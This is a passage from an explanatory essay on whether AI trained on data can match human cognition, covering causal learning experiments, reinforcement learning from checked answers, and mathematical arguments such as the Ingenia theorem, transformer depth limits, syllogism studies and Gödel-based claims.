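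Experiments can't settle every counterfactual either. Suppose half the patients who take a pill in a large trial survive, and so do half of those who don't take it. The pill may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have survived. Both possibilities would produce the same results, so the trial can't show whether a patient who took the pill and died would have survived without it.

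Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that observations leave such questions open for almost all causal models, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports. Extra assumptions can sometimes settle them. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from sequences of tokens if the tokens come in a known order and meet some standard conditions. For example, if Y always changed a second after X, Y could not be controlling X, although a hidden timer might be controlling both.

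### Reading about experiments

A language model is better placed than the watcher, because text includes reports such as "I switched X on and Y came on". Asked about ChatGPT in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl conceded that he had overlooked this. He had tried ChatGPT on a story about a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot on a captain's signal and either shot would kill. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the prisoner would have died even if the first soldier had not fired. Pearl still maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model and would have to start from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

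In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) developed a similar suspicion into the conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the answer was in their training text, and so repeat causal facts like parrots. People can learn a causal fact, such as that temperature falls with altitude, by taking measurements or by reading Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues admit that proving the conjecture would require tracing such facts in the training data, which is practically impossible.

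Their own tests give it mixed support. GPT-3 answered 61% of 36 questions about everyday physics correctly and GPT-4 answered 92%, but the questions were already public when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Another test stated causal relations among made-up things called "quab", "blaong" and "wahrg", and GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about what followed from them. It can hardly have memorized facts about these things, but the test only required deducing from stated causes, not discovering new ones.

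Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a network trained by imitation could discover new causal connections. They trained it to imitate an expert in a game with five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed every round. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to push one variable as high as possible. D never affected E in the training rounds, but it was a major influence on E in the test rounds, when the network made its own moves. The network found the connection and scored close to the maximum, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched strategies based on correlation.

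The network could not have repeated the connection from its training data, which never contained it. But it had an ideal experimenter to copy, and it still had to run its own experiments during the test. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, which was trained only to predict text, on a word game where an object's colour, shape or texture determined the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples of the game, in which only two of these features mattered. Chinchilla could then work out that the third feature mattered in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

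In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) tested whether a transformer could answer counterfactual questions. They trained it on text about 59,049 small causal systems. The text included the results of interventions and, for all but 1,000 of the systems, correct answers to counterfactual questions. On the remaining 1,000, the transformer's answers were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average answer. They also edited the transformer's internal activity, much as others had done with the Othello network. In the example they give, adding a causal connection this way changed the answers correctly.

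That transformer was trained on counterfactual answers about 58,049 other systems, each with only four variables, so it had seen many examples of an easy version of the problem. Even so, these experiments refute the claim that a network trained to predict passive data can only repeat its training data. They don't show whether a large language model is doing so when it explains why bread rises.

### Choosing what to test

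A model that understands reports of experiments may still be bad at designing them. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a limited budget for observing simulated systems and intervening in them, and asked them to find the direct causes of an outcome. The variables had random names, so memorized facts were no help. *CausaLab* (2026) uses an invented system of crystals for the same reason.

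The hard part is separating direct causes from indirect ones. If A affects B and B affects the outcome, changing A changes the outcome too, so an experimenter has to hold B fixed while changing A to see whether A also has a direct effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when Liu and colleagues gave it results from controlled experiments of this kind, but in only 9 when the experiments let the other variables change.

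Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of the models' errors to inadequate evidence and very few to misreading it. Their method inflates this figure somewhat, because a model that never tests a variable has no evidence to misread. Still, the models seemed to lack the idea of a controlled experiment. When the researchers multiplied the budget by 125, success rose from 17% to 78%, mostly because the model tested more variables, though it still rarely held the other variables fixed while testing one.

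The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, however, ran controlled experiments without being told to, and found the right causes every time in one comparison. Three other models started running such experiments after receiving a written five-step procedure, and their success rates reached 87%, 73% and 40%. Poor experimental design is therefore a weakness of particular models, not of language models in general. It is unclear whether training on text alone could have produced Astra's skill, because developers also train such models by reinforcement learning.

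### Children as experimenters

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that children discover things by exploring, while language models pass on what other people have discovered, much as libraries do. She also discusses the limits of AI in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026). Much of the evidence about children comes from the blicket detector, a machine that lights up or plays music when objects called blickets are placed on it. The machine can follow an "or" rule, where any one blicket activates it, or an "and" rule, where several are needed at once. Preschool children readily learn the "and" rule from suitable evidence, while adults tend to assume the "or" rule.

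In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, tested whether exploring helps adults. They gave 306 people a machine of this kind and four objects. A third of the participants chose their own tests. Another third each watched one explorer's tests and their results. The rest proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. Under the "and" rule, 69% of the explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers and 12% of the proposers.

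The watchers had the same data as the explorers, so an ideal statistical learner would have done equally well in either group. One likely reason for the difference is that an explorer chooses a test to answer a question she has in mind, while a watcher may be wondering about something else when the result appears. Watchers may also have paid less attention, and the proposers were probably confused by results that didn't come from their own tests. If the first explanation is right, even a complete record of an experiment can be less useful to a learner than the experiment was to the person who chose it.

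Language models can explore too. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier research in which the models handled "or" rules well and failed on "and" rules, like adults in the older experiments. In Samiei and colleagues' version, GPT-5 found both the "and" rule and the right objects in 22 of 24 trials (92%), compared with 34 of the 51 human explorers (67%). The other five models succeeded less often than people, at rates from 4% to 63%. GPT-5's result weakens the claim that models can only transmit, but the game is a narrow test of exploration. It has only 32 possible answers, and the experimenter supplies the question, whereas a toddler dropping a spoon has to choose what to test.

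### Thinking that leaves no record

Some of what people know, such as a baker's sense of dough, never reaches a training set because nobody records it. Much of ordinary thinking also goes unrecorded. A published proof doesn't show the failed attempts or the moment when its author began to suspect a mistake.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that this explains why AI systems do some hard things brilliantly and fail at easier ones. Their "dark matter" is thinking that shapes behaviour but is hard to infer from it, including monitoring one's own thinking, changing strategy, finding explanations, understanding other people and learning throughout life. For example, they asked leading models to build a web page for practising chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with impossible positions,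 even though the code already included a chess library that could have checked them. A novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces draggable but would probably notice that the exercises didn't work.

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may not make this particular mistake, but they propose three kinds of data to address the general problem. Researchers could fit psychological models to people's behaviour and train networks on the hidden quantities those models estimate. They could track people's eyes or ask them to think aloud. They could also record brain activity while people work, though the largest brain datasets mostly cover vision and language, which AI systems already handle well.

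Their diagnosis is plausible, but a network may not need to learn self-monitoring from people. Training that rewards a model only when every chess position on its web page is legal might teach it to check its work without any brain data. Either way, the model would still be learning from examples.

### Learning after training

Someone who learns something by experiment can usually remember it the next day. A released language model's weights normally stay fixed, so it can use a new fact only while that fact is in its prompt. Software can save notes and add them to later prompts. An apprentice baker can also keep notes, but her manual skill improves with practice too.

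Developers can't solve this just by continuing to train the network. It uses the same weights for old and new tasks, and the loss counts only the examples it is currently training on, so new training can overwrite what it learned before. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add 1 to other numbers and then trained it to add 2. It quickly lost the ability to do the first set of sums. Mixing old examples into the new training helps prevent this. According to an influential 1995 theory, the hippocampus does something similar by storing recent experiences and replaying them so that the cortex can learn them gradually.

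Developers also keep weights fixed partly for commercial and safety reasons. They would have to keep retesting a model that kept changing, and users could teach it falsehoods. The fact that released models don't learn from their users is therefore weak evidence about what neural networks can do, although the networks' tendency to forget is a real technical problem.

### What the critics of scaling propose

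Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several well-known researchers who have left large AI companies to look for something better than larger language models. Most want to change the data or the training objective, but still expect networks to learn from data.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs, favours a design called JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. A network that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess the position of every leaf on a windy tree. JEPA converts each scene into a shorter internal description and predicts only the next description:

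$$\text{loss}=\lVert \text{Pred}(\text{Enc}(x),a)-\text{Enc}(y)\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the present scene, $y$ is a later one, and $a$ is an action taken in between, if there is one. Enc produces the descriptions and Pred makes the prediction. The descriptions can omit the leaves. Giving every scene the same description would also make the loss zero, so designers have to add a safeguard against that. Meta's researchers trained one version, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot using the model could move objects it had never encountered. JEPA is statistical in the broad sense, but it has a new objective and its data include actions.

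David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over long periods. They want rewards to come from measurable results in the world, such as a user's heart rate for a health assistant, and not only from people's opinions of an answer. This would be reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, which is also statistical in the broad sense but would supply the interventions missing from the lamp example.

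AlphaZero, which learned chess by reinforcement learning, plays well in positions it has never encountered. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches only "level one and three-fourths", and he went too far in arguing that a chess program trained this way can compare moves it has tried but can infer nothing about one it hasn't. Still, nothing guarantees that a network will generalize correctly to untried actions, and a causal model would help.

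Acting doesn't automatically make learning efficient either. The Transformer article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. The writer had also spent her childhood seeing and moving around, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but the data gap clearly extends beyond language.

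Neurosymbolic systems depart further from statistical learning. They combine a network with a component that manipulates symbols by explicit rules, an approach the psychologist Gary Marcus has defended for decades. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, and a program then deduces what follows. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems in 2024. The language model learned from examples, but programmers wrote the rules of deduction. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, the independent researcher Seol (2026) instead proposes building networks from differently structured parts for vision, hearing and memory. This would change the networks' inductive bias, but they would still learn statistically.

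Ilya Sutskever is harder to classify. He says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He complains that models generalize badly, but that complaint is compatible with learning from data, and he has not published a method that others could assess.

### Learning from checked answers

Developers already use a limited form of learning from experience, on problems whose answers a program can check. A model might write eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and the checker gives a score of 1 to those with the right answer and 0 to the rest. One common method then compares each score $r_i$ with the group's average:

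$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of the eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The training program adjusts the weights to make solutions with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised a model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71%.

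Each round of solutions and scores adds new data, but if all eight solutions are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. Some researchers therefore doubt that this training can create new abilities rather than make existing ones more reliable.

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

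$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 2%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is over 99%. Yue and colleagues found that models with the extra training did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that the training mostly helps models find solutions they could already produce occasionally.

More attempts also make it more likely that a model will reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. In June 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct, and the trained models then kept their lead. In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia had reported that longer training on more varied problems enabled a model to solve some problems that the original model never solved,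 however many attempts it had.

Part of the dispute disappears on long tasks, where small gains per step compound, as small gains per token do in a ten-digit sum. If training raises a model's reliability on each step of a 100-step proof from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the proof rises from about one in 38,000 to 37%. The training has only sharpened skills the model already had, but the model can now do something it practically never did before.

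Mineault and colleagues think recent progress has been largely of this kind. They compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with the length they complete half the time, measuring length by how long the tasks take people. If the risk of failure is the same at every moment, the ratio of the first length to the second is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32. A lower ratio means the risk falls during the task, for instance because the worker notices and corrects mistakes. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the length that models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed at about 0.2, compared with about 0.04 for people. Mineault and colleagues infer that newer models make fewer errors per step but have not become better at recovering from them. However, the human figure combines people of different abilities, which would lower the ratio even if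 none of them corrected mistakes.

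## Mathematical arguments that learning from data must fall short

Tests measure only the models that exist now, so supporters of scaling can always tell critics to wait for the next one. A mathematical proof that learning from data must fall short would rule out that reply for every future model that meets its assumptions. Several researchers claim to have found such a proof, and most of the dispute is about whether their assumptions fit real people and real machines.

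### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that machine learning cannot produce human-like cognition in any realistic amount of time. They grant that thinking is computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. But they argue that finding it from examples of human behaviour is intractable, because as situations get more complex, the time needed soon exceeds what any computer could manage.

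They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each sample pairs a situation $s$ with a behaviour $b$ that people might show in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. The engineer's task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program $A$ that fits in the available memory and satisfies

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}[A(s)\in B_s]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n)$$

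Here $n$ is the length of the situations, $\mathcal{D}_n$ is the distribution they come from, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours people might show in situation $s$. A program that picked behaviours at random would pick one from $B_s$ with probability $|B_s|/|B|$. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat this probability by a margin $\varepsilon(n)$, which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. If the situations are 10,000 bits long, $d$ is 2 and half of all behaviours are human-like, a program that is right 50.000001% of the time is good enough. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success isn't negligible either.

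The proof connects this task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone can draw samples that pair a string $x$ of $n$ bits with a single bit $y$, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most $k$ bits predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly, or no program of that size is right more often than

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{2^{\,n^{\gamma}}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $n$ is 10,000, the extra term is about $10^{-30}$. The problem is to work out which of the two is true.

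Perfect-vs-Chance can be hard even though its two possibilities are far apart, because a short program can produce data that look random. The output of a good cipher, for example, looks random to anyone without the key, but the key makes every bit predictable. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem.

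Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method samples from the problem, treating each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as a behaviour.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
3. Repeat these steps many times, because the method may succeed only occasionally, and keep the best program.
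4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

The method will eventually find a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, and will find nothing if none does. Every step is fast, so this procedure would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, which means Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that does not behave even approximately like a person. If a system seems very human-like, they argue, people haven't tested it critically enough. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language, because people can use each one in an unlimited range of situations. They add that engineers couldn't avoid the theorem's limit by building the mind piece by piece. Even if there were a fast way to learn each piece, there could be no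 fast way to put the pieces together, because the two methods combined would be a fast way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

### Human behaviour is a particular distribution

The first step of the reduction uses samples unrelated to human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that a method for learning human behaviour need not work on such samples. The description of Dr. Ingenia's task defines $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows $\mathcal{D}$ to be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything a short program can produce, and theorists have known roughly that since the 1980s.

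Human behaviour is much more structured than that. For example, people's chess moves are nearly always legal, which rules out most possible distributions before anyone looks at the data.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof uses no facts about people, so it would equally show that learning to recognize the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even make it intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. An argument with this consequence must contain an error, which here is the switch between distributions.

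The general mistake is to treat the worst case as the actual case. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. That problem is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists for formulas made of conditions with only two parts each, such as "A or not B". Similarly, a 1992 proof shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with just two hidden units can fit a given set of examples, but Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) stress in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* that this doesn't make every practical training problem hard.

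Van Rooij and colleagues say their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty, because their hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under better conditions than any real engineer. Clean data do make the task easier, but having to cope with any distribution makes it harder, so the real task could be easier than the one in their proof.

Guerzhoy considers one possible answer, which he finds suggested in the paper and in a social media post by van Rooij. The distribution is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. He replies that this condition still allows the output of ciphers, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. According to a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch linguistics site, van Rooij and colleagues' theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification is large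 because every useful learner makes such assumptions. The journal that had published the theorem published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that Radboud University publicized the same year, van Rooij and Guest still called AI systems decoys.

Existing language models also cast doubt on the conclusion of Van Rooij and colleagues, who say that today's systems fail even the theorem's very low standard. Writing is human behaviour, and we can treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the behaviour. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 means that it typically assigns about 14% probability to the token a person actually wrote, which is thousands of times better than chance, given tens of thousands of possible tokens. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about what happens as situations become ever more complex, and writing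 is only part of what people do. But it suggests that the theorem is a poor guide to what learning can achieve in practice.

### Networks that answer at once

Theorems about particular network designs are on firmer ground, because researchers can define a design exactly. The classic example is about the perceptron, which in its simplest form has a single layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that it cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Such a perceptron answers "true" when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is positive, so its weights would have to satisfy

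$$b<0,\qquad w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b<0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$, but adding the outer two gives $w_1+w_2+2b<0$. No weights can satisfy both, so no amount of data would help this perceptron. A second layer of units removes the problem.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a more general limit for transformers in 2023. A transformer passes its input through the same number of layers whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer input means more work side by side in each layer, but no more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute anything such a network can compute in one pass. This kind of circuit has a fixed number of layers of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. (Their proof assumes that the network's numbers gain digits only slowly as the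 input grows.)

Suppose a model reads a list of swaps for a row of cups, such as "swap the first and third cups", and has to give the final order. With two cups this is easy, because only an odd number of swaps changes the order, and a threshold circuit can count the swaps all at once. Five cups can be in 120 different orders, and no similar shortcut is known. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. Most theorists believe that constant-depth threshold circuits can't solve every problem in that class, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can track five cups through arbitrarily long lists of swaps, whatever its training data.

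The limit is less severe for short lists. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so 1,000 swaps need only ten rounds. A network with enough layers for ten rounds could therefore represent the solution, though training might not find it.

A model that can write before it answers avoids the limit. Starting from ABCDE, it reads "swap the first and third cups" and writes CBADE. For the next swap, it needs only the order it has just written. It passes through its layers at least once for every swap, so a longer list gets more steps. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that tasks like this one can be solved if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, transformers can in principle solve every problem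 an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained small transformers to track five objects. The transformers did well when they wrote out the steps but badly when they had to answer immediately.

People also need steps to track a series of swaps. Someone watching a street performer shuffle cups updates her idea of their order one swap at a time. If she had one second to look at a printed list of 1,000 swaps, she couldn't give the final order either. The same limit would apply to a transformer whose weights an engineer had set by hand, so the theorem is not about learning from data.

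### Syllogisms

*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) makes a claim about data. It considers syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion, such as "Some lawyers are presidents; no presidents are scientists; therefore some lawyers are not scientists". Each of the three statements is one of four types ("all", "some", "no" or "some are not"), and the terms in the premises can be arranged in four ways, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 forms, of which only 24 are valid. By the paper's standard, a system reasons at the symbolic level if it recognizes every valid syllogism and can produce a counterexample to every invalid one.

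They accept that neural networks can do this, and have designed one that arranges spheres to represent the premises and needs no training data. But they deny that a network could learn to do it by training on more examples.

Part of their case concerns softmax, the function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. From "All A are B" and "All B are C", it follows that all A are C and also that some A are C (assuming there are any A). A model completing "Therefore, ... A are C" can't give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100%. But these are the probabilities of writing each word, not the probabilities that each conclusion is true. A person finishing the sentence would also have to pick one word. If asked about each conclusion separately, the model could answer "yes" to both with near certainty.

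Dong and colleagues also argue that training one network to go from premises to conclusion gives it conflicting goals. To recognize objects, it should fill in what it can't see, such as the hidden half of a circle, but to reason, it must not add anything to the premises. They demonstrate this with Euler Net, an image network that reads premises as pairs of overlapping circles. It sometimes treated half-circles as whole ones and drew a conclusion from them. When the researchers trained it to reject one kind of faulty picture, they could always draw another kind that fell in between. But a network doesn't need an example of every input to handle it correctly. The tiny networks that add ten-digit numbers have never seen most of the sums they get right. The demonstration also raises a question about drawing rather than logic, since someone must decide how much of a circle can be missing before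 it stops counting as a circle.

Dong and colleagues also argue that training stops once a system reaches 100% accuracy, so it can never advance from correct answers to real reasoning. But training usually reduces loss, which can keep falling after every answer is right. A model that gives each right answer a probability of 0.6 can be 100% accurate and still have a loss of 0.51. Developers could also reward correct explanations.

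The experiments are more informative than these arguments. Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms, with four kinds of names for the terms, and checked its explanations as well as its answers.

| Names of the terms | Right answer | Right answer and right explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 99.6% | 93.4% |
| Double words, such as "City_Socrates" | 99.6% | 91.4% |
| Simple symbols, such as "S" | 98.0% | 92.2% |
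| Long random strings | 100% | 90.2% |

The scores for answers are less impressive than they look, because the same answer is correct for 232 of the 256 forms. A program that always gave that answer would score 90.6%. GPT-5 still did much better, getting seven of 1,024 answers wrong, while that program would get 96 wrong. GPT-5's explanations were weaker, and 77 of its right answers came with wrong explanations. This fits the claim that correct answers don't guarantee sound reasoning, but it isn't evidence of a permanent limit. In earlier work by the same researchers, GPT-3.5 scored at most 46.9% on the stricter measure and a version of GPT-4 scored at most 82.4%.

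Euler Net's results are similar. It scored 99.8% on test pictures like those it had trained on, but only 56% when the circles had random sizes and positions. The researchers then repeatedly added pictures it got wrong to its training data, and after 19 rounds it scored 97.8%. They took the remaining 2.2% as a sign that more data won't close the gap, but they stopped after 20 rounds. On another test covering all 24 valid forms, it scored 76% and was perfect on only eight of them. Its training pictures couldn't separate all the forms, because "some A are B" is true of several arrangements of circles. Other training data might not have this fault.

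People don't reach the symbolic level either. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and two colleagues asked students whether conclusions followed logically from premises. The students accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. In 2024 Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues found that the larger models in Google's PaLM 2 family were more accurate on syllogisms than people, although they made some of the same mistakes. So a machine's failure to reach the symbolic level doesn't by itself show that it lacks something people have. People can learn to draw circles and check their answers, but a fair comparison would let the machine do that too. Dong and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't say whether GPT-5's explanations are worse than ours.

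### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued for the much stronger claim that human thought isn't computation at all. Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in books from 1989 and 1994.

These arguments start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Let $F$ be a system of axioms and rules that a computer could follow and that covers basic arithmetic. $F$ is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence $G_F$ that is true exactly when $F$ can't prove it. If $F$ could prove $G_F$, it could also prove the opposite. So if $F$ is consistent, it can't prove $G_F$, and $G_F$ is therefore true.

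Lucas then supposes that some such system $F$ produces a mathematician's reasoning. She can follow Gödel's proof and see that $G_F$ is true, but $F$ can't prove $G_F$, so her reasoning must go beyond $F$. The same argument works for any other system, so according to Lucas no machine can be equivalent to her mind.

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument, is that the mathematician has shown only a conditional:

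$$\text{if } F \text{ is consistent, then } G_F$$

A person and the formal system $F$ can both prove that if $F$ is consistent, then its Gödel sentence $G_F$ is true. To conclude that $G_F$ is true, the person must also know that $F$ is consistent, and Gödel proved that a consistent $F$ can't prove its own consistency. Lucas's argument therefore assumes that a person can do something $F$ cannot, which is what he set out to prove.

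She probably couldn't. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust the usual axioms of arithmetic, but $F$ would have to describe everything that affects her mathematical judgment. It might be as complicated as her brain, and she could not hope to check it for contradictions. Her confidence in her own reasoning wouldn't show that $F$ is free of contradictions either. Gottlob Frege was confident in his axioms for arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

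Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument is about what they would accept after careful reflection. But his argument still requires them to know that such reflection would never lead them to accept a contradiction. Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. His theorem doesn't rule out the second possibility.

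Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would apply equally to programs that engineers write by hand, including the symbolic programs that many critics of neural networks prefer, so it would not be an objection to learning from data in particular. Penrose accepts this, and tries to explain the difference between human minds and computers by unknown physics in the brain.

### What a sound proof would need

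Some learners provably can't learn certain things. *The subset parity learning problem* discusses one example. Someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of 100 bits. The learner receives many strings, each with a label that indicates whether the number of 1s in the chosen positions is odd, and has to learn to predict the label. Methods that learn by following gradients, as backpropagation does, can't do this in polynomial time. A guess with one wrong position is right exactly half the time, just like a guess with fifty wrong positions, so the loss doesn't show which guesses are close, and there are about $10^{30}$ possible choices to search. But a method that treats each labelled string as an equation can find the positions by solving little more than 100 equations together.

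This proof works because both the task and the kind of learner have exact definitions. A proof about human cognition would need an equally precise definition of human-like behaviour, including which situations count and how closely a machine must match people in them. Too strict a standard would make the proof trivial. As Guerzhoy notes, no learner could predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key, but nobody would call that an interesting limit on AI. Existing models may already meet a standard that is too loose. Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that human behaviour has no stable distribution, might say that no exact definition is possible. If that is true, a proof like van Rooij and colleagues' is impossible too.

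The proof would also have to specify the learner's inductive bias. If a program can match a given target, a learner with that program built in succeeds without any data. So nobody can prove that every possible learner would fail to learn human behaviour unless no program could produce that behaviour. A proof could cover a particular kind of learner, such as a transformer trained by backpropagation from random weights, but it would not rule out other kinds.

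Children learn to behave like people from a limited amount of experience, so if thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, at least one learner has a suitable bias. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find a bias that good, but nobody has proved that they can't.

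## Which failures would show a difference in kind

Without a proof that learning from data must fall short, critics have to argue from the mistakes that models make. Some of these mistakes are striking because people find the tasks easy. But the same mistake can have different causes. A language model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have no general procedure for counting. Or it may be able to count but have trouble working out which letters are there, because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as ten letters.

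### Reading a failure

A difference in kind would appear as a shortfall that more data and computing power of the same sort would not remove. The most direct test is to compare models that differ in size or in the amount of data they were trained on. If errors fall steadily as size or data increases, further increases will probably reduce them more. If errors stay level, that is evidence of a difference in kind. The evidence is weaker when an answer counts as correct only if every step is right, because a model can get much better at each step before it completes a long answer correctly.

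Researchers can also check whether accuracy depends on how often a task appears in the training text. Someone who knows how to add can work out 4,817 + 2,396 even if she has never seen that sum, so a model that succeeds only on familiar sums has probably not learned the rule. Changing the names or numbers in a problem is a similar test. If the solution takes the same steps, a model that follows them should do about as well as before.

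People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison gives them the same instructions, practice and tools as the model. Researchers can also test whether a small addition, such as a few worked examples, room to write out steps, or a calculator, removes the failure. If it does, the model already had most of what it needed, provided the addition didn't supply the missing ability itself, as a complete solution would.

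The last resort is to look inside the network, as researchers did with the Othello player, to see whether it computes a general rule or adds up many rules of thumb. None of these checks is conclusive alone. The clearest case so far is the recurrent network that failed Marcus's ABA task, because there is a proof that no number of examples with the old syllables would have helped it with new ones.

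### Competence and performance

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, what she knows about her language, from her performance, what she says and understands on a given occasion. The distinction applies to other abilities too. Someone who can multiply three-digit numbers on paper may make mistakes when she does it in her head, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't know how to multiply.

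Good performance can also occur without competence. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been watching for small movements that people unintentionally made when he reached the right number of taps.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses this story as a warning about AI in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She considers AI a kind of alien intelligence and wants researchers to study it with methods developed for babies and animals. The case for this is strong because psychologists who study babies can't rely on what their subjects tell them and have had to learn to rule out simpler explanations, as Marcus did by comparing ABB with AAB.

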